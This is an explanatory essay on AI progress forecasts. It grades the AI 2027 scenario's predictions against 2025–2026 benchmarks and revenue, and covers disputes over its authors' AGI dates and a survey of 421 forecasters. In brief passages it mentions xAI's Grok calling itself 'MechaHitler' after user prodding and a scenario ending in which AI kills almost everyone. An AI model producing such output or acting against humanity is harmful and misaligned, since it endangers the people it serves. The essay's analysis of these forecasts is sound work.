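Models released after August 2025 made that month look like a poor time to announce a slowdown. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that time horizons had doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and every four months since. By July 2026 the best models could often do tasks that take a human 12 to 24 hours, and METR no longer had standard tasks hard enough to measure them well. Wiblin had been preparing a video about why experts now expected AGI later, but by the time he published it, opinion had shifted back towards earlier dates. He traces the change to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which convinced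 many programmers in December 2025 that they could leave an AI to do substantial projects alone.

Greenblatt also changed his forecast in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), raising his chance of full automation by the end of 2028 to just under 30%. He had previously put the chance by the start of 2029, effectively the same deadline, at 25% and then at 15%. Several models in a row had beaten his expectations, and time horizons had doubled roughly every three and a half months over 2025 as a whole.

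Greenblatt had also tested the new models on two software projects that would take people between 3 and 30 years. The models completed what looked like 3 to 12 months' worth of work, though the code was low quality. They did so well because they could write their own tests and keep correcting their mistakes until the program passed. Greenblatt had expected time horizons on easily checked software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but he now thought they were about twenty times as long.

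He was more cautious about research that is harder to check. When he asked the AI to improve something in AI research that experts had already optimised, it made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. It was poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, and he thought this kind of judgement was improving more slowly than other skills. He also called his probabilities unstable. The AI Futures Project made a similar shift. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

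Wiblin gives four reasons to be careful with METR's numbers, which don't show that AGI is close. The tasks are mostly clearly specified software problems, which AI is unusually good at. Coding is only one part of AI research. The people METR compares the models with are new to the code, and someone who knew it well might need as little as a tenth of the time. And a 50% success rate doesn't mean that a second attempt will fix every failure, because by METR's rule of thumb, AI always succeeds at about a third of such tasks, sometimes at another third and never at the rest.

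These are good reasons to doubt an early date for AGI, but they were equally true before GPT-5. The slowdown argument depends on progress having slowed in 2025, and by METR's measure it sped up.

### Forecasts that were too cautious

Critics also say that safety advocates' predictions always come too early, and there is some support for this. *2025 in AI predictions* found that the forecasts it graded for 2025 mostly overestimated AI. But the collection includes forecasts by company executives and enthusiasts as well as safety researchers, and people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to make striking short-term predictions. It also credits Marcus with correctly forecasting that no AI system would solve more than four of a set of difficult tasks by the end of the year.

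Cotra's 2020 forecast is the best-known example of the opposite mistake. She estimated how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI, using comparisons with biology such as the amount of computation in a human brain. She then projected that someone would be able to afford that much around 2050.

The result depended heavily on algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computing power needed. Suppose AI needs twenty more doublings of effective computing power, and cheaper chips and bigger budgets provide half a doubling a year. The wait is twenty years if better algorithms add another half a doubling a year, and ten years if they add one and a half.

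Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress turned out to be far too low. She had relied on the only study available at the time and rounded its estimate down. She moved her forecast to an earlier date before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. She said this was mostly because she had thought and talked more about the question.

Some readers suspect that she favored a date that sounded respectable. They point out that her revision changed about five parts of the model, so in 2020 she had more than one opportunity to reach an earlier date. Her defenders reply that she could not have used studies that didn't exist yet. Either way, her estimate was cautious. Her original date of 2050 may still prove right, but one of the main assumptions behind it was wrong.

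AI progress in mathematics also surprised forecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people how likely AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts in the field put the chance at 8.6%, and superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, put it at 2.3%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, a few weeks before GPT-5 came out. Yudkowsky and Christiano, who disagreed about much else, had both thought there was only a modest chance of this happening so soon.

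## What AI 2027 said 2025 would look like

A median date of 2028 or 2030 could not be proved wrong in 2025, but AI 2027 also made predictions for 2025 itself. The scenario, published in April, described something much more modest than a transformative model that summer. Anyone who took GPT-5 as a refutation had to assume that AI 2027 had predicted one.

### Stumbling agents

The AI 2027 chapter on mid-2025 is titled "Stumbling Agents". An agent is an AI that carries out a task over many steps, for instance by operating a computer. In the chapter, companies advertise agents as personal assistants that can order a burrito or add up a month's expenses. The agents look impressive in hand-picked demonstrations but are unreliable in practice, and social media fills with stories of tasks they bungled. The better agents are expensive, and the personal assistants are not widely used.

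Coding agents do better. They take instructions through workplace chat programs, make substantial changes to code on their own, and sometimes save a programmer hours or even days. They begin to change programming as a profession without much public attention.

In the 2025 chapters of AI 2027, AI does not transform the economy. Late in the year, the leading company finishes training Agent-1, which is very good at helping with AI research, but the public doesn't get it until 2026. In his launch-day summary on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that the team expected "gradually improving AI agents" in both 2025 and 2026. In the scenario, the mainstream view that "maybe the hype will blow over" lasts until late 2026. Public disappointment with GPT-5 in August 2025 would fit this scenario.

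*Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (July 2025), written by a reader of the scenario, suggested that GPT-5 might give a better idea of the pace of progress. One of AI 2027's co-authors agreed that GPT-5's release was worth watching. This is a much weaker claim than predicting that GPT-5 would be transformative, and critics who attribute that prediction to AI 2027 are wrong.

When the AI Futures Project graded AI 2027 in February 2026, it found most of the description accurate. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT agent in July with an animation of it booking a trip, and few people used it. By September, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning money at a rate of over $500 million a year, and usage had grown more than tenfold in three months. The project thought coding agents might have been slightly more reliable than it had expected, though people did not seem to give them many instructions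 through workplace chat.

They were less sure about their prediction that chatbots in ordinary use would no longer misbehave as badly as some had in 2023 and 2024. In July 2025 xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because users had encouraged it. One reader pointed out another apparent miss. He had understood the story to mean that the leading company would keep its best model to itself for at least four months, but the real delay seemed to be about one month. The authors agreed and said they had forgotten to mention it.

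Many of these descriptions were easy to get right. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* criticised an online tracker that had given the scenario "100% accuracy", because the predictions it counted were obvious, very general or already true in April. AI 2027's authors admitted that their account of how companies train chatbots to follow written rules was easy to get right. The scenario's numerical forecasts are a harder test.

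### The numerical forecasts

| Measure | AI 2027's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real problems in open-source software) | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% by mid-2025, 80.9% by the end of the year |
| OSWorld (everyday tasks on a computer) | 65% by mid-2025 | 45.2% in mid-July, 72.6% by the end of the year |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
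| Valuation of the leading company | $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI at $500 billion in October |
| Speed-up of AI research from AI | About 1.5 times by early 2026 | Well below the forecast |

The year-end benchmark scores are from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.

AI 2027's clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified. The best score was about 72% when AI 2027 came out, and it forecast a rise of 13 points, to about 85%, by summer 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points, or about a fifth of the forecast gain. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored practically the same, 74.9%. A critic in August 2025 could have pointed out that OpenAI's new flagship was ten points below the forecast, which would have been a better argument than most that critics actually made.

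The forecast seemed reasonable because it roughly continued a linear trend. One commenter on *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* traced the scores of Anthropic's Sonnet models from 33.4% in June 2024 to 72.7% in May 2025, a gain of about 3.5 points a month. Another three months at that rate would have taken them to about 83%. But progress slowed, and the best score was still below 85% at the end of the year.

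Part of the dispute was over which score to count. Anthropic also reported 80.2% for Claude Sonnet 4 when the model could use extra computing power to work on several attempts in parallel. Some readers wanted to include that score, which would cut the shortfall to about five points. AI 2027 had not specified which kind of score its forecast referred to. Another reader warned that newer models might have seen the benchmark's answers in training, since the tasks had been public since 2023. But that would have made the scores too high, so it can't explain the shortfall.

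When AI 2027 came out, the best AI score on OSWorld was 38%, while a typical skilled non-expert gets about 70%. By mid-July the best AI had reached 45.2%, twenty points short of the forecast. The co-author who replied to the post said "mid-2025" was intended to mean the end of August, but admitted that he had never made this clear and that July was also a natural reading.

Scores then rose quickly. At the end of September, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 61% on a repaired version of the test, and in early October an agent built on GPT-5 scored about 70% by choosing the best of ten attempts. The forecast therefore came true about a month after the end of August. This comparison is rough because the forecast was for the original test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 28% on the original and 36% on the repaired version, while OpenAI's Operator scored 38% on the original and 31% on the repaired version.

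By the end of 2025, the models were also close to AI 2027's forecast for early 2026, though still below it. AI 2027 gives Agent-1 80% on OSWorld, 85% on Cybench (hacking problems from professional competitions) and 1.3 on RE-Bench (research engineering problems in machine learning). According to Epoch AI, the best scores at the end of 2025 were 72.6%, 82% and 1.13.

OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than AI 2027 said it would. This counts against the slowdown argument, because customers were spending more on products that had supposedly disappointed them. OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion to $500 billion about four months later than in the story. The supply of computing power was mostly on schedule, but the largest single training run may not have been. The AI Futures Project guessed that no company had yet done a substantially larger one than OpenAI's for GPT-4.5, which was released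 in February 2025. It considered this guess very uncertain because companies reveal so little about training.

The speed-up of AI research was furthest behind, at 17% of the predicted pace. The forecasters measured progress from their original estimate for April 2025, which they now considered too high, so the figure doesn't mean that AI gave researchers 17% of the predicted help.

Suppose a forecaster believes in April that AI is making research 10% faster, and she predicts 25% by December. The speed-up is actually zero in April and 13% in December. It has grown by 13 points, nearly the 15 she predicted, but measured from her 10% estimate it has grown by only 3 of the 15, or 20%. Kokotajlo argued that something similar had happened here, with AI's help growing about as fast as expected but from a lower level. The level also matters, because a takeoff requires a large speed-up.

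### How the authors arrived at 65%

To combine these results, the authors gave each one a pace multiplier, which is how fast reality moved relative to the scenario. A multiplier of 1 means events were on schedule, and 0.5 means they moved at half the scenario's speed. For example, OpenAI's valuation rises from its April level to $500 billion in somewhat under three months in the scenario, but in reality this took more than six. Lifland later put the multiplier for valuation at 0.44.

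The authors then grouped the predictions into categories and averaged the categories. This gave between 58% and 66%, depending on the kind of average, and they chose roughly 65% as the headline figure. Averaging the individual predictions instead gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The results differ because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. On a hypothetical scorecard with seven computing predictions at 1.0 and one research speed prediction at 0.2, the average of all eight is 0.9. If computing and research speed each count as one category, the average is 0.6.

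Averaging by category makes sense because the authors mainly wanted to learn how quickly AI was becoming more capable. They were fairly confident about how much computing power companies would have, but much less confident about how capable that computing power would make their models. Seven predictions about data centres and chips shouldn't outweigh direct measurements of what AI can do. Averaging this way also lowered the authors' own grade by ten points. But a category with only one or two predictions can then greatly affect the result, so the 65% figure is less precise than it looks.

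AI 2027 came out in April 2025, and its takeoff year begins 21 months later, in January 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 21 ÷ 0.65, or about 32 months, which moves the start of takeoff to December 2027. The scenario originally reaches superintelligence after 32 months, in December 2027. At the slower pace, that takes about 49 months, until May 2029. This is how the authors got their range of late 2027 to mid-2029.

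The projected date depends on which average pace and which event one chooses. At 75% of the scenario's pace, its first 21 months take 28 and end in August 2027. At 65%, the story's leading company has fully automated coding in March 2028 instead of March 2027.

All of this assumes that the pace stays the same, which is a large assumption. The AI Futures Project said in the scenario that its forecasts for 2025 and 2026 relied heavily on extending straight-line trends, and that it was much less certain about 2027, when AI would begin to speed up its own development. A sceptic could accept everything in the 2025 chapters and still reject the takeoff, so accurate forecasts for 2025 support the later chapters only a little. If AI continues to help with research less than predicted, the takeoff could be delayed by more than the average multiplier implies.

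### The misdrawn graph

The AI Futures Project had also shared a graph of how time horizons at 80% reliability would grow if AI followed the scenario, but the line on it contained an error. In the February grading, the project found that real time horizons had grown at 0.66 times the pace on that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical AI 2027 trajectory from the model it had built in April 2025.

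The nine months from April to the end of December brought about six months of progress as measured by the published line, or slightly more than nine months as measured by the corrected line. AI 2027 therefore looks clearly too optimistic by the published line but almost exactly right by the corrected one.

Critics could fairly judge AI 2027 by its published trajectory, because that was the forecast readers saw, and nobody outside the team could have been expected to know that the underlying model implied a slower one. Forecasters who could replace a published forecast after seeing the results would rarely be wrong. The corrected trajectory is still useful for evaluating the April 2025 model, because it came from that model and was not drawn to fit later data. It suggests that the model predicted time horizons better than the published graph did.

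The pace in AI 2027 is also hard to pin down with a single curve. For the end of 2026, the trajectory from the old model gives an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks. When the authors adjusted their newer model by hand to follow the same story, it gave about a year. Critics and defenders who use time horizons to check AI 2027 at the end of 2026 will have to say which trajectory they mean.

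### Outside gradings and later revisions

In the February grading, the authors assessed their own work. They decided which predictions to count, how to group them and when a description was right in spirit. They published a spreadsheet of the numerical results, so others can check those more easily than the judgements about the story's descriptions.

The outside grading from July 2025, *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule*, was harsher. It used only the benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, and guessed that AI agents might take six months to reach the predicted scores instead of three. It calculated that self-improving AI would arrive in 2029 if the whole scenario ran at half speed, but called this highly speculative and warned that the release date of a single model could change the picture. The AI 2027 co-author agreed that the results should push people towards slightly later dates,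 but thought two early data points could not support much more than that.

Later results were mixed. AI reached the OSWorld target, at least on the repaired version of the test, almost exactly six months after AI 2027 came out. That is half the predicted speed if the deadline was early July, as the outside grader assumed, but about 83% of it if the deadline was the end of August. AI had still not reached the SWE-bench Verified target after six months.

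The AI 2027 team later raised its estimate of the pace of progress. A few months after the first grading, Lifland said that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario and that valuations were about on schedule. In August 2026 the team put the overall pace at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's, and Kokotajlo used 75% as a single figure. The team calculated that at that speed the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

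Some of the rise from 65% to 75% came from a change in which predictions were graded, not from AI speeding up. The later grading left out predictions whose dates had passed, including the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025, so the bad miss on SWE-bench Verified no longer counted.

The new grading also covered parts of 2026. The authors thought their chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had held up very well, but that much of the next one, "China Wakes Up", was a miss. They saw no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects, as it begins to do in the story. Their largest numerical error was in predicting how important the public would consider AI, which did not increase in the survey they had chosen to measure it. As of 2 October 2026, the AI Futures Project had not published a newer grading.

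## "AI 2027 postponed": the dispute of November 2025 over the authors' dates

In November 2025, three months before his team published its first grading of AI 2027, Kokotajlo wrote that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario", according to a record of past forecasts that the AI Futures Project published in January 2026. He added that the team's timelines had already been longer than 2027 when the scenario came out, and were now a bit longer still. His usual estimate had become "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though".

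In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus took this as an admission of defeat. He described AI 2027 as the scenario in which AGI arrives in 2027 and "in short order kills us all". He complained that Vice President Vance had mentioned it, that popular podcasts had embraced it without letting him reply, and that the United States was rebuilding its economy and its AI policy around a myth.

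Marcus also reported that Krishnan was "frankly pissed that he was sold a bill of goods". The wording is Marcus's. Krishnan had already declared imminent AGI disproved in August, so Kokotajlo's post can hardly have changed his mind. But his complaint would be fair if AI 2027 had told readers in April that its authors expected AGI in 2027.

Marcus drew two conclusions, but Kokotajlo's post supports only the first. Marcus wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. Kokotajlo's median date was in 2030, so that is just about right if the decade ends in December 2029, but the odds are roughly even if it ends a year later. Marcus also wrote that AGI "is NOT in fact coming in Trump's second term", which ends in January 2029. Kokotajlo's forecast of "around 2030", with lots of uncertainty, still leaves a real chance of AGI before then.

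### The dates the authors gave in April 2025

When AI 2027 came out, its authors' median dates were later than 2027. The table lists the superhuman coder separately from AGI, by which the authors meant an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Forecaster | Part in AI 2027 | Superhuman coder, median (80% interval) | AGI, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Lead author of the scenario | Early 2028 | 2028 |
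| Eli Lifland | Author of the scenario and the timelines forecast | 2030 (2026 to beyond 2050) | 2031 |
| Nikola Jurkovic | Timelines forecast only | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | – |
| Three forecasters from the company FutureSearch | Timelines forecast only | 2033 (2027 to beyond 2050) | – |

Critics and defenders both tend to treat the scenario's writers and its other contributors as one group. The 2033 median shows that some contributors were much more cautious than the scenario, but they didn't write it. Quoting their date as what "the AI 2027 authors" believed makes the authors look more cautious than they were.

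The forecasters also published two computer models to explain their reasoning, though the scenario's year did not come from these models. One extended METR's trend in time horizons until it reached the level of a superhuman coder. The other started from the date when AI would max out a set of research engineering problems and added the time needed to overcome each remaining weakness, such as trouble with very large codebases. Lifland and Jurkovic reported that the models gave medians of 2027 and 2028 with Lifland's inputs. With Jurkovic's inputs, both gave 2027.

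Lifland's own median was later because he allowed for the possibility that the models were flawed or incomplete. So a reader who stopped at the models' results would have come away with 2027 or 2028, although the forecasters' overall judgements ranged from 2028 to 2033.

### Why the title said 2027

The title "AI 2027" named a year earlier than any of the authors' median forecasts. One reader found this very odd, and pointed out that if those medians were right, the warning would lose credibility just before people needed it.

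Lifland answered that every author considered 2027 roughly the most likely year for the superhuman coder. Each gave at least about a 20% chance of one by the end of 2027, and Kokotajlo gave nearly 50%, so the year in the title was close to his median. But an author who gave 20% thought there was about an 80% chance that 2027 would end without a superhuman coder, which few people who saw the title would have guessed.

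The authors had chosen 2027 because it was Kokotajlo's median for AGI in early 2024, when Lifland wrote the first draft. Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that shifting the whole story by a year or two would have taken a lot of work. He had told the reader the same thing, adding that 2027 seemed about as justifiable as 2028.

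A year's difference is small compared with the uncertainty in these forecasts, so it was reasonable to leave the plot unchanged. It was a worse decision to keep the title without a prominent explanation. Lifland sympathised with the worry that the team would lose credibility if 2027 passed without a superhuman coder, and he thought it plausible that they should have set the story later.

The authors did try in other ways not to sound too certain. Lifland told AXRP that the team wrote two endings partly because a single one might have made it look more confident than it was. But both endings branch off from the same events in 2027, so they convey doubt about whether things will go well, but not about the timing. On 22 November 2025 the AI Futures Project added a note to the foreword saying that 2027 had been its modal year and that its medians were "somewhat longer". That note would have prevented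 much of the dispute if it had been there in April.

Krishnan's complaint, as Marcus reports it, is partly fair, because a busy official could easily have read the title as the authors' expected date. But the authors had not concealed their later dates, which they had published in April in a supplement on the same website.

### Errors in the timelines models

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the timelines models that made 2027 look likely. He had read their code as well as the written description. He thought their structure was highly questionable and that the authors had hardly tested them against data.

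One assumption he criticized was that time horizons might grow faster than exponentially. Lifland gave this a 45% chance and Jurkovic 40%. In that version, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before (4.05 months, then 3.65, and so on). An endless series of these doublings takes 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months in total, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon in less than four years, whatever the starting point.

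A Reddit user tested how much this mattered by changing the starting time horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. Its forecast therefore depended little on what current AI can do. titotal also objected that the authors had allowed for no uncertainty in the 10% figure.

He also found that the code did not match the authors' description of how AI would speed up research on the way to the superhuman coder. For example, if the speed-up was 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end, it should have been 1.87 halfway, but the code produced 3.06. The authors estimated that this mistake alone made the forecast for the superhuman coder about nine months too early.

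The authors paid titotal and another critic $500 each, and replied at length that they disagreed with most of the critique. They argued that an AI much more capable than people would beat them at tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite. If such an AI is possible, they reasoned, time horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially. This is a good argument that such growth will occur, but it doesn't establish how soon, and the forecast date depends on that. The authors admitted that their thinking on this had been underdeveloped when they published.

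They also defended using a model despite its flaws. People make decisions that depend on when AGI might arrive, such as whether to start a long degree, and the authors thought a model combined with intuition was a better guide than intuition alone.

Correcting the mistakes and making several other improvements moved the time-horizon model's median, with Lifland's inputs, from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Lifland's own median of 2030 looks better in hindsight than the model's original result, because he had expected the model to contain errors. But AI 2027 had offered the models as evidence that 2027 was plausible, and that evidence looked stronger to readers in April than it was.

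### What the newspapers reported in January 2026

At the end of December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new model, and several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had moved back his date for the end of the world. The headline in Inc. was "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline". Kokotajlo had not predicted that AI would end humanity in 2027. In the scenario, AI kills almost everyone in 2030, and only in one of the two endings.

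The AI Futures Project published a list of errors in the coverage:

- The Guardian, Inc. and the Daily Mirror implied that the authors had been confident of reaching some milestone in 2027.
- The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the authors' old modal year with a result from the new model that was closer to a median.
- The same four newspapers treated the date on the new model's website as Kokotajlo's, when it came from Lifland's inputs.

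The last two errors together exaggerated the delay. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of between two and three years, and Lifland's had moved from 2031 to January 2035, a delay of about three and a half to four years. Someone who starts from the shared modal year of 2027 and ends with Lifland's date gets a delay of about eight years, which neither man had announced.

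The website's date also came from a single run of the model with every input set to its median value, which does not quite give the median date. When several uncertain steps must happen in sequence, this method can give a much earlier date than the true median. Suppose AGI requires three successive steps, each with a 70% chance of taking one year and a 30% chance of taking six. The median for each step is one year, so this method gives three years. But the chance that all three steps take one year is 0.7³, or 34%, and the median for the whole process is eight years.

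The authors accepted some of the blame. They had not displayed their old medians or their new modal year prominently, so a journalist comparing their old and new dates would have found the wrong pair of numbers first. They changed the website to open with Kokotajlo's inputs.

Voss (2026) repeated the mistake after it had been corrected, reporting on 12 October 2026 in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034 in January 2026. Both years are wrong, and by October he had spent most of the year moving his dates earlier.

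### Does the date always recede?

A more serious charge is that forecasters always say AGI is a few years away, then quietly push the date back as it approaches. The AI Futures Project has recorded how both men's median forecasts changed, so readers can check this.

| When | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Not recorded |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | Not recorded |
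| November 2020 | 2030 | Not recorded |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 by December | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Some of the early entries are rough. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040 but no median. Lifland later worked out that this might imply a median of around 2070. The entry for November 2020 is Kokotajlo's date for a "point of no return", which need not be the date AGI arrives.

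Over the whole period, both men moved their dates much earlier, the opposite of repeatedly postponing them. Kokotajlo moved his about forty years earlier between 2018 and the end of 2022. Lifland moved his about thirty years earlier between 2021 and April 2025, partly because he had underestimated how quickly AI would improve on two well-known tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

The critics have a much better case if they measure from a later date. In December 2022 Kokotajlo thought AGI was about four and a half years away. Three years later, in January 2026, he thought it was nearly five years away. Nearly all of the change in his forecast happened in 2025, when his median date moved later by about three and a half years. Lifland's moved later by about two and a half.

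Both men changed their minds because of evidence. The passage of time explains little of the change, since a single year without AGI barely moves a median. When Kokotajlo moved to 2028, he cited Lifland and Jurkovic's work on the gap between benchmarks and real research, and also mentioned a slowdown in pretraining. Lifland moved to 2033 after correcting the timelines model and learning that AI tools had slowed developers down in METR's trial. These were good reasons to move, but several consecutive revisions in the same direction suggest that the original dates were too early, or that both forecasters were slow to adjust to the evidence.

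A forecaster who knew that the date would keep moving later could add the expected delay now. So a series of revisions that all go the same way is suspicious, and the direction of the next ones matters.

### The dates moved earlier again in 2026

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
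| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027, previously the end of 2028 | 2027, previously about 2030 |

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates for the automated coder earlier, having said beforehand that it would revise in both directions. By August, Kokotajlo's date was about two years earlier than it had been in December, and Lifland's was about two and a half years earlier. These dates cannot be compared directly with the AGI medians of 2025, because the automated coder is a narrower milestone.

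The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, also relied less on time horizons, because nobody knew how long a time horizon an automated coder would need. The authors preferred to look at how much faster AI makes programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo's best guess was that they worked twice as fast with AI as without it, a gain of 100%, and that the gain was doubling every five months. He thought an automated coder would make coding about twenty times as fast, a gain of 1,900%. Going from 100% to 1,900% takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which points to May 2028. The team's full model also includes AI speeding up the research itself, which helped bring his final date forward to November 2027.

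His starting figure was very uncertain. A METR study had found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought those numbers were too low because enthusiastic users of AI were less likely to take part. Anthropic staff's estimates of their own speed-up averaged four times. Kokotajlo and Lifland also still disagreed widely about how long an automated coder might take to arrive. Kokotajlo was 90% sure of one by April 2030, while Lifland's 90% date was October 2070.

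The latest update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November 2026 with the subtitle "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". It used a different milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. A company has one when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All the authors now thought this would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed AI development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, close to what they had earlier called AGI, would arrive before 2028.

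Their main reason was a METR report from five days earlier, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put it five months ahead of AI 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. A year after Marcus's post, the authors had gone from judging progress to be behind their scenario's schedule to judging it ahead on the measure that matters most for a takeoff.

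A model whose forecast missed this badly in one direction could easily miss in the other. Outsiders also cannot check much of the new evidence. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important data from their report, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) described. No figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate would have surprised METR.

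Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show it completing much shorter tasks than AI 2027 or METR's trend would suggest. He found that the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts implied. This challenges the assumption that progress on benchmarks carries over to real research, on which AI 2027's early dates partly depend.

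In late November, Kokotajlo discussed his dates with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo called the full automation of AI research "slightly more likely than not in 2027", but said it might take until 2028 or 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040. He gave a 10–20% chance that AI would improve itself explosively within three years without needing much more hardware; Kokotajlo thought this was more likely than not.

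Marcus's announcement was therefore partly accurate. Kokotajlo had moved his median about two years later and had said openly that events were behind the scenario. But 2027 had not been his median at publication, and Marcus's statement that AGI "ain't actually coming in 2027" was his own forecast, which cannot yet be confirmed.

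## How 421 forecasters worried about AI did on 2025

The AI 2027 team is only a handful of people, and its mistakes may not be typical of safety advocates. A survey by AI Digest, a website of AI explainers and demonstrations, and researchers from the AI Futures Project gives a broader test. It collected forecasts for the end of 2025 and ran from 30 November 2024 to January 2025, and 421 people answered at least part of it. According to *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), the survey began when people were arguing about whether scaling had hit a wall, much as they did in the months after GPT-5.

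Across five benchmarks, the respondents' median forecast was very close on two, too high on one and too low on two. AI companies' revenue was almost double what they expected. On the whole, the forecasts were not clearly too high, which is evidence against the claim that safety advocates as a group expected far too much of 2025.

### Who the forecasters were

AI Digest found most of the respondents through X and its newsletter. Epoch AI reports that 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less.

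The organisers also asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning AI that can do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the respondents expected it by 2030, and 90% by 2040. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Someone who gives that answer can still think a tolerable outcome is much more likely, so "doomer" is too narrow a label for the sample.

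The forecasters included several of the people critics had in mind. Cotra came 3rd on the leaderboard and Wildeford 14th. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, two of AI 2027's authors, Larsen and Kokotajlo, came 16th and 41st out of 413 ranked forecasters.

### The benchmark forecasts

| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score when the survey ran | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
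|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning research problems | 0.60 (later 0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real problems in open-source software | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Hacking problems from professional competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Everyday tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics problems with checkable answers | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

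On RE-Bench, the code a model starts with scores 0 and a strong solution by a human expert scores 1. The other scores are percentages of problems solved. Two of the starting scores changed because OpenAI announced o3 in December, while the survey was still open.

Respondents' only overestimate was on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, where they were seven points too high. AI 2027's forecast was also too high. Some respondents had argued that companies were training their models specifically to do well on the benchmark, and others that benchmark scores usually climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. Epoch AI thought these arguments were broadly right and was slightly puzzled that scores had not come closer to 90%. The models it had tested had between them solved 87% of the problems, but no single model had solved that many.

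The forecasters' largest miss was on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, where they predicted too low a score. Some expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because those would attract scrutiny. Others called the benchmark hard without projecting its trend. AI Digest had also told them that the best score was 35%, unaware that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. If they had started from 45% and expected the same gain of 27 points, they would have forecast 72%, still ten points too low.

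Epoch AI originally listed the OSWorld result as 66.3% and called the forecast fairly close. The corrected figure is 72.6%, so the forecast was clearly too low. However, scores are hard to compare over time because a July 2025 update changed most of the tasks, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live websites.

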